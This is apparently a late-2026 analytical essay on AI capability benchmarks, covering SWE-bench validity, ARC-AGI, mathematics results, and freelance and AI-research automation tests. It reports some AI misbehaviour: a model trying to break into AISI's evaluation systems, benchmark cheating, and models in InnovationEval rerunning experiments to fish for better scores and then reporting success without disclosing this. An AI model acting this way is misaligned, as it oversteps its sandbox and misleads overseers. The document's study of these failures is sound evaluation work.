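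These rates can't be used to correct benchmark scores. Gray Swan chose its scenarios to measure cheating, and a model that often cheats in them may have no chance to on a mathematics exam. But a rate of 62.8% is a good reason to inspect how Gemini 3.8 Flash got its other results, including its 73.8% on DeepSWE.

Cheating can also reveal an ability that the test wasn't designed to measure. AISI once accidentally made a hacking task impossible to solve. The model wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service, and used it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt is relevant to loss-of-control risk, even though the model's score on that task would be worthless.

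### Construct validity in one benchmark

A test can be free of all these problems and still not measure the ability it is named after. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, shows what construct validity requires. It consists of about 500 real bugs from open-source software. The model edits the code, and a program runs software tests on the result. People often treat the score as a measure of skill in software engineering, which is reasonable only if

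- the software tests accept good fixes and reject bad ones,
- the model finds its fixes in ways that would also work on a new bug,
- the bugs are representative of what software engineers do, and
- models with higher scores also do better on real projects.

*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 16% of the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594), had tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%.

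The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and was already close to that limit. Further gains might have come mostly from models that had learned what the faulty tests checked for. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026.

The second condition failed less often. Besides o4-mini's five false fixes, CAISI found that o3 had twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. Such errors inflate the score, while the faulty tests lower it, so the two could cancel out and leave the score about right by accident.

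Repairing the faulty tests would make the benchmark a better measure of bug-fixing, but the third condition would still be doubtful. Every problem starts with a bug that someone has already found and described, whereas engineers also have to notice what has gone wrong and decide what to build.

### How much a good result on new questions should count

Suppose that someone thinks a high score is equally likely to reflect a general ability or an artefact. They expect the score to hold up on new questions with probability 0.9 if the ability is general and 0.2 if the score is an artefact. These numbers are only illustrative. If the score does hold up, the probability of a general ability rises to

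(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.82, or 82%.

If it doesn't hold up, the probability falls to 11%.

This calculation is weak because it allows for only two explanations. A model might also have a real but narrow skill, such as solving school word problems and little else. It would do just as well on new word problems, so its score should also hold up with probability 0.9. If all three explanations start out equally likely, the probabilities after the score holds up are 45% for a general ability, 45% for a narrow skill and 10% for an artefact. More new questions in the same format would eventually rule out the artefact, but the other two explanations would remain equally likely, at 50% each.

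Researchers need tasks on which a general ability and a narrow skill would lead to different results to tell the two apart. GSM1k has no such tasks, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately made its problems almost indistinguishable from GSM8K's. That similarity makes GSM1k a good test for memorised answers, but it also means that a model could get every problem right with no ability beyond school mathematics.

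## Learning unfamiliar tasks quickly: the ARC-AGI tests

Distinguishing a general ability from a narrow skill requires a test with tasks that nobody has practised for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed such a test, and its three versions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, have become the best-known tests of fluid ability. In March 2026 the strongest AI models scored below 1% on the third version. Less than six months later, one of them scored 99.9%. Better models, better harnesses or practice on similar puzzles could explain the rise.

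### Buying skill

A machine can play superb chess without any general ability. Chollet's explanation was that developers can make a program skilled either by writing their own knowledge into it, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by giving it practically unlimited practice.

His extreme case is a program that stores situations from a video game and a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored situations, it would play very well but be useless at any other game. OpenAI Five, a real system, trained on the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably, and it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

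Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

and the measure averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. To put the last three terms on one scale, imagine the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies. Experience is the share it picks up during practice, counting only information that is relevant and new to it. Generalisation difficulty is the share that would still be missing if one had the system's starting state and the shortest program that handles the practice examples perfectly.

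For example, suppose two systems master the same game (skill 1) and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One practises briefly, so its experience is 0.2 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.7. It scores 0.7 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2), or 2.3. The other practises nearly every situation that will come up, so its experience is 0.8 and the difficulty is only 0.1. It scores 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8), or 0.11. The first system's score is 21 times as high, although both play equally well.

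Nobody can calculate this measure for a real model, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet didn't present it as the only valid definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) describes efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence can be reduced to it. A low score also doesn't mean that a system is safe, since a system that acquired its hacking skill through an enormous amount of practice would score poorly.

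### Three generations of puzzles

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is designed to control prior knowledge and experience, two terms that nobody can calculate. Its tasks rely only on what developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, along with small numbers and basic geometry. Each task comes with only a few examples, to limit experience.

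Each task in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, a diagonal line grows across the grid until it hits a red obstacle and rebounds. The solver then has to complete an unfinished line in a new grid, with every cell correct. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. A task might include a key that links colours to numbers of holes, and the solver has to recolour each shape according to its number of holes. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-2 task.

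ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched it on 25 March 2026 and described it in a technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, including a click and an undo. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. In the public game ls20, the player moves a block through a maze and has to discover that stepping on certain tiles changes a pattern, which must match the one at the exit. Random moves win the first level about once in 355 tries. The designers rejected any later level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

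Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, and the last 55 are reserved for a competition whose entries run offline. The designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that every person can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level.

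### Scoring by actions

Completing a game is not enough for a high score, because the agent also has to do it in few actions. For each level,

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)².

The baseline is the number of actions taken by a roughly mid-ranked player among those who completed the level on their first attempt. If that player needed 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

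A low score can therefore mean that an agent fails or that it succeeds inefficiently. A score of 7.8% could come from an agent that completes every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people need, or from one that plays efficiently but rarely gets past the early levels. To save money, official runs stop an agent on any level where it has used five times the human median number of actions.

Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score heavily penalizes exploratory moves but does not penalize internal computation. An agent may reason for hours, or simulate a thousand moves in code, before it presses one button. The score is thus a fair measure of how much an agent learns from each observation, but it does not measure the time or money the agent uses.

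### Results up to December 2026

Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow until AI systems began to adapt or reason while taking the test. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a system that trained further on each task's examples reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's first reasoning models improved sharply on the test around the same time. Larger language models that answered without such reasoning still did badly in March 2026, so more pre-training alone had not been enough.

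The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq then reached 75% on the public tasks for under $8 per task, using GPT-5.2 and its own harness. In the 2026 results, which the foundation released on 4 December, four competition teams passed 85% on the private tasks, and the winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

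The table shows the main results for commercial models on ARC-AGI-3 and the cost of the whole run where ARC Prize reported it. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
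| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% ($8,900) | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Progress was uneven within 2026 too. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% when the foundation studied 160 of their runs that spring. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

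Astra used actions efficiently, but its best run cost about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, so a person cost at most $21 per game. Under the standard harness, more reasoning made Astra cheaper because it needed fewer moves and so fewer calls to the model. It scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for about half that at maximum effort.

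### What the harness supplies

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol started a dispute over how much of the ability comes from the model itself. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had settled an open problem in mathematics did so badly at simple two-dimensional games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 29 July 2026) reports that the company turned on two settings, one that kept the model's reasoning between moves and one that condensed long records. With both on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

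Neither setting contains any information about the games. Without these settings, Sol lost its reasoning after every move, except for what it had written down. A person with the same limitation would do badly at an unfamiliar game however clever they were, so the low score partly reflected the harness. A fair test of what a model can learn should let it retain what it has worked out.

Some other harnesses supply much more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%. However, the researchers reran games that had gone badly and kept the better result, and the public games are the easier ones. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports a rise to 85% for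 the same model with a different harness of this type. In such harnesses, the designers have already decided how an agent should approach an unfamiliar game, which is a large part of what the test was meant to measure.

The foundation had anticipated this problem and, before the launch, hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the public games. It then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that scores achieved with such harnesses partly reflect the intelligence of the people who build them, and it kept those scores off its official leaderboard.

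It also inferred from the 97.1% that models could see the games well enough. This is less convincing, because the Duke harness let the model run code on its past observations, and code can pick out objects that are hard to spot in thousands of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, some of the low scores early in 2026 were weak evidence of how well models learn.

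But the harness can't explain most of the progress during 2026, because the best score under the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 81.2% in December. Special harnesses have also become less useful. *Tycho* (2026) added a component that represents each game's rules as a program. This reduced the number of actions by only 4–6% for the GPT-6.2 models and by 6–14% for Claude models in one of its set-ups. The newest models evidently do most of this modelling unprompted. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

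The dispute matters less for judging danger than for judging models, since anyone who misuses a model will choose the best harness available. It matters more for forecasting, because an ability that needs only a memory should appear in other settings, but one that depends on a hand-built strategy for grid games may not.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Chollet wrote in 2019 that a good test should avoid tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 turned out not to meet that condition. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of such puzzles would cover so many of the possibilities that few hidden tasks would be new to the model.

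The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used "green" for the number 3 and "magenta" for 6. ARC uses the same colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This is good evidence that the training data contained many ARC tasks, though it doesn't show how much they raised the score.

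Very small models can solve many of these puzzles without general ability. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. This is a legitimate result on Chollet's measure, because the network started with almost no knowledge and saw only about a thousand puzzles. But the network can do nothing else, so a high ARC score alone is poor evidence of broad ability.

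Practice explains less of the performance on ARC-AGI-3. The designers checked that the games differed by asking whether one program that solved two of them could be much shorter than two separate programs. Memorising the public games would therefore help little with the hidden ones. Leaks can't fully explain the results either, because the winning competition entry scored 72.56% while running offline on games that only a few partners have seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tried a few moves at a time and recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, though some submissions used weights further trained with reinforcement learning.

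It is still reasonable to argue that practice explains the results. A model trained on thousands of invented grid games could have learned general tactics for them, such as trying each button once, watching what moves, and looking for two patterns that ought to match. Each hidden game would then have new rules but be of a familiar kind. The action score can't rule this out, because it counts only the experience an agent gains inside the game, not its prior knowledge. A model that needed ten moves because it reasons well would get the same score as one that needed ten because it had practised on a million similar games. Human testers also have years of experience with video games, but they haven't practised on that scale.

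Outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't yet say how much each explanation contributes. Tests on other kinds of unfamiliar systems would help, such as an invented language with hidden grammar rules or a simulated machine with unlabelled controls. If the models learned those as quickly as people do, practice on grid games would be an unlikely explanation. But practice may also have built a broader ability. Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that a small model trained on simple games also improved on written reasoning problems.

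*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that matching human efficiency does not show that a model formed the same concepts as a person or revised its guesses in the same way. This matters for understanding the model's reasoning, but much less for judging whether it could navigate an unfamiliar computer system.

The best models of late 2026 can probably work out the rules and goal of a small, self-contained system about as efficiently as people can, provided they can retain their own reasoning. This is fluid ability as the test defines it, and models showed almost none of it in March. There is much less evidence that this ability extends to unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

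### What the test's designers now think

In March the foundation argued that a reasoning model can automate a field only if it knows enough about the field and can get exact feedback on its answers. It argued that people's reasoning isn't tied to their knowledge in this way. It also said that to beat ARC-AGI-3, a system must match human action efficiency on hidden games it has not seen before. With the provider adapter, Astra essentially met this standard on the semi-private games.

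By December the foundation had changed its emphasis. According to Faisal, it now says that frontier AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalised them. It thinks the same abilities (acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration) underlie both the games and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the "invention gap", its term for the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

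This is a large concession about the abilities ARC-AGI-3 was built to test, but not a claim that AI has become general. The foundation says it aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so each new version concentrates on what current models do badly. A score near zero at launch therefore partly reflects how the designers chose the tasks, and is weak evidence of how long the gap will last. AI took about five years to score well on ARC-AGI-1 and a little over five months on ARC-AGI-3.

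### From one game to weeks of work

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning over a short period, with the median human attempt lasting 7.4 minutes. Nothing in a game changes until the player acts, and the game shows immediately when a level is complete. Someone starting a new job has to learn for months, often from colleagues who disagree, and may not discover until the end of a project that an early decision was wrong.

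The test also scores each game separately and averages the results, so the final score doesn't show whether an agent learned anything in the first game that helped in the fiftieth. Chollet's formal measure makes the same simplification by resetting the system to a blank state before each task, although he notes that one could extend it to learning that continues across tasks.

Memory will probably be the main difficulty over longer periods. In Frieder's system, the agent keeps what it learns about a game in its files and in the text it is currently working with, and its weights don't change. A screen contains 4,096 cells, so a hundred moves produce over 400,000 numbers. An agent that works for weeks has to discard or condense nearly everything it observes, often before it can know what will matter. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra's score fell 36 percentage points when it had to rely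 on its own notes within a single short game. Better note-taking may solve this. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with notes alone, which suggests that models are improving at it, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test note-taking over weeks.

Chollet also said that a good benchmark should show how well its scores predict success at real tasks. The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 compares models with people at the games, but does not compare game results with results at work. Researchers could do so by giving an agent a large, unfamiliar codebase to maintain for a month, then checking whether it makes fewer mistakes in the fourth week than in the first, and whether it improves as fast as a newly hired engineer.

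## From test scores to research and paid work

Researchers can check whether high test scores lead to useful work by looking at results people wanted for their own sake. By December 2026, AI had produced many such results in mathematics, but it still failed most of the time in the most realistic public tests of paid work. Research on AI itself resembles both mathematics and paid work. It matters most for catastrophic risk because AI that improves AI could strengthen every other risk-relevant capability.

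### Mathematics

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, has original problems with definite answers that a program can check. The hardest, in Tier 4, are research-level. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to launch coverage in Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers.

That score doesn't prove that Astra can do research. Whoever wrote each problem already knew the answer, and the program checks only that answer, so a model can get full marks with a flawed argument. Unsolved problems are a stricter test, because a model can't have memorised the answer and a proof has to be right at every step.

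*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the LessWrong user djbinder posted in December 2026, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. A ranked list is more informative than a company's announcements because it includes the problems that nobody solved, whereas a company that reported 32 solutions might have tried thousands of problems.

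A problem thought to be open may already be solved in an obscure paper, and a model that finds the paper has only shown skill at searching. This is unlikely to explain many of the 32, since specialists follow the most-discussed problems closely. AI systems weren't mainly finding counterexamples either, which a computer can sometimes do by trying a huge number of cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

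Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that by 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Krakauer and colleagues define emergent intelligence as doing more with less, and the short version is much better evidence of that than the long one. Some of the reduction may only reflect tidier code, so mathematicians still have to work out how many new ideas the proof contains.

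Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Someone has already stated the problem precisely, the solver needs no information from outside the literature, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Above all, a program such as Lean can check whether a proof is valid.

Reliable checking makes even an unreliable model useful. Suppose that a model finds a valid proof in 1% of attempts. With a checker that never errs, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof, and nobody has to read the failures. Now suppose that the checker wrongly accepts 2% of the bad attempts. The share of accepted proofs that are valid is then

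0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.34,

so about two-thirds of them are wrong and an expert has to read them all. The model is equally good in both cases. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about fields in which checking is slow or unreliable, and that includes most paid work.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the company Scale, tests AI agents on work that clients paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and web apps. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work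 is at least as good as the freelancer's.

Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that at the launch in October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 0.8%. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, though the judges had graded only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. If it had failed all the others, it would still have scored 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a rate of 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of the full 240 projects.

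Better harnesses probably account for part of this sixfold rise. The 2026 agents had a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while other models had $50, because its tokens cost more. But Claude Opus 4.8 had much the same harness and reached only 8.3%, so the model itself evidently matters a lot.

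Some of the failures are hard to spot. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to turn a scanned plan into a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures.

Failures like this one also make automatic grading unreliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it accepted about as much of four earlier models' work as people did. The judge then graded two newer models far too generously.

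| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the AI judge passed every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, people would have rejected 65% of the projects the judge passed (11.65 of every 17.9). The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can still track relative progress. But to catch the fake bathroom picture, it would have had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, and operating such software is among the things agents do worst. A developer who used this judge as the reward in reinforcement learning would train a model to produce work that looks finished, whether or not it is.

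The Remote Labor Index also shows that a task's length is a poor guide to its difficulty across different kinds of work. As human completion time rises, models fail more often on METR's software tasks, but their success rate on the index stays flat or rises slightly. Models finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

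Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more than 50 industries. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 models scored below 25% overall and 2.6% on the hardest tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing the benchmark's fields by their place in the economy rather than by where AI will matter most. Their own benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields that include cybersecurity, biology and AI self-improvement. Their objection is stronger when the concern is catastrophe, because a model that can't handle real-estate paperwork may be excellent at finding software flaws, and averaging the two scores hides this.

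Low scores can also come from how designers choose tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes how the makers of APEX-Agents, a test of work in banking, consulting and law, used language models to help make its tasks harder. It is unclear how closely the finished tasks still resemble ordinary work. A benchmark built this way may understate how much of a real job AI could already do.

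### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to avoid these problems by giving models its staff's own tasks and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a small trial from February 2026, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate three tasks:

- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's.
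- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey results. After about 40 comments in two rounds, it still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.
- ChatGPT Atlas copied an article onto a publishing platform, but invented the footnotes.

Ho gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of doing each task well enough by the end of the year.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the next, larger round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, research on data centres and the planning of experiments. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October, in *We tried to automate Epoch*, that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, and that their work met 65% of the requirements on the graders' lists.

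A model that scores 65% may complete far fewer than 65% of the tasks, because it can meet most of the requirements and still almost never meet all of them. As with exact-match scoring, the number of tasks it completes could jump while its average score rises steadily. Hong and colleagues also warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements. For instance, AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

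In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures, which its own setup had caused, as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1's characteristic failure was in design. Although it had many examples of Epoch AI's style, it crammed so much information into a chart that readers would have struggled to find the point, whereas a human designer made a simple chart.

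In November 2026 Hong published results for six newer models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness when they have to decide whether a draft is ready.

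The result that no model passed any task partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. Epoch AI had earlier removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models master, the set will always consist of tasks that models fail.

The 17-point gap could also be partly luck. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A gap of 17 would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the true gap could easily be 5 points or 30. Other evaluators disagree about which model is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, thinks that GPT-6.2 Astra is intelligent but less useful than its predecessor in many ways, which fits Hong's results.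 But Kan and colleagues rank Astra first on GDPx, despite its poor results in software engineering. A model's rank therefore depends heavily on which work the test includes, and we can't tell from a single index of benchmark scores which model would do a particular job better.

### Automating AI research

AI research deserves separate attention because success would feed on itself. If models can do the work that produces better models, progress could speed up in every field at once. How much it speeds up depends on the tasks that remain for people. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly. The rest still takes 1 − f of the original time, so research becomes faster by a factor of

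1 ÷ (1 − f).

If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast, and if it does 90%, ten times as fast. So partial automation is already important, but a few tasks that are hard to automate can slow the whole process. The calculation leaves out the time experiments take to run on computers, which faster thinking doesn't shorten.

Companies describe their models as useful research staff. Latent Space reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. After using over 20 billion tokens on practical tasks, Latent Space's writers described Astra as one of a new class of fully capable AI engineers. Both descriptions are impressions, and the first comes from the company that sells the model. They also describe a limited role, since interns and engineers mostly work on problems that someone else has chosen.

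FrontierML, a benchmark from November 2026, tests a part of AI research that suits models well. Clark (2026) explains in *Import AI 481* that an agent has to deliver a working model for a task such as generating screenshots, with a 12-hour session on a basic computer and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on data and computing power. Across the 21 tasks, stronger agents reliably got better results when they had more money. In 28% of attempts, agents trained a new model from scratch or added newly trained parts to an existing one. So AI could already use money to produce better AI on a small scale, at least where the task came with a clear measure of success.

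InnovationEval tests something harder, whether a model can come up with a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of time on AI chips, no internet access, and instructions to invent a better post-training method. Epoch AI compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

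On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains from repeated runs, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will beat the average by about 1.5 points through luck alone. Records of their reasoning show that both models recognised this. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't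 mention them at all. A laboratory that received such reports would have to check every result, which would cancel much of the benefit of automation.

Owen and Bye then tested newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 abandoned its attempt to implement SDPO after several failed experiments. Contamination normally inflates scores, but neither model got SDPO fully working even though the idea was available to them, so a lack of original ideas can't be the only obstacle.

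The experiment still sets a very high standard. Epoch AI used a single paper and picked one that had succeeded, whereas most research ideas fail. A fair comparison would give human researchers the same starting point and the same 3,000 hours of computing time, and many would probably not match SDPO either. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not reliably produce a publishable advance on their own. It is much weaker evidence that they were worse than a typical researcher, and it doesn't measure how much they help researchers who supervise them.

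### Why work lags behind tests

Missing context, the most charitable explanation, doesn't account for all of these failures. A model may fail because, like any stranger, it doesn't know what an employer wants, but Epoch AI gave its models roughly what a new employee would get, and the freelance agents had the client's brief and files. In February, 40 detailed comments were not enough to fix Claude's article. A person could have asked questions along the way, so better communication would probably help, but it wouldn't have stopped Astra from misreading its own failed runs.

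That failure looks more like weak judgement, meaning poor decisions about what matters and whether a result makes sense. *DAYJOB* (2026), by Surge AI, a company that sells training data, gives an example from tax work. Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To avoid tax on up to $250,000 of profit, she needed to have lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told her that both dates would qualify. That answer would have earned full marks in an exam, but it didn't warn her, as a good accountant would have, that she would lose the exemption if a delay pushed the sale past August 2027.

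An agent's judgement may depend partly on its harness. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, and that adding a separate critic improved the results. If a second copy of the same kind of model can spot some of the faults, the first copy must have had the ability to recognise them but not used it. But a critic that can't operate the software will miss the same faults as the worker, as the over-generous AI judge shows.

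The lack of automatic checks explains a good deal more. Mantell and Stewart report that models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting results, and developers can train a model most easily where a program can reward success. InnovationEval weakens this explanation, because its agents failed even though they could measure their own numerical score. But each measurement required a training run, and chance affected the result. In mathematics, Lean can reject a faulty proof step without error and with little computation. A field can therefore be checkable in principle and still give a model too little feedback to learn from, and AI research will often be like this.

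The length of a task seems less important by itself, since models can evidently learn long tasks that have a definite goal. Mantell and Stewart describe a test on *Slay the Spire*, a long strategy game in which the agent clicks through a huge number of decisions on a screen. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest setting they won at most 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Models can draw on a lot of knowledge about this game, which is nearly ten years old, but GPT-6 Astra also won 35% of games at the hardest setting of a sequel that came out in 2026.

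Models are also quickly getting better at operating software, which should help them with freelance projects. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

The simplest explanation is that performance on real work lags behind test scores by a year or two and will catch up. The Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in less than a year. Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points between the October and November rounds of Epoch AI's study, and OpenAI's gained none, if the two rounds are comparable. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

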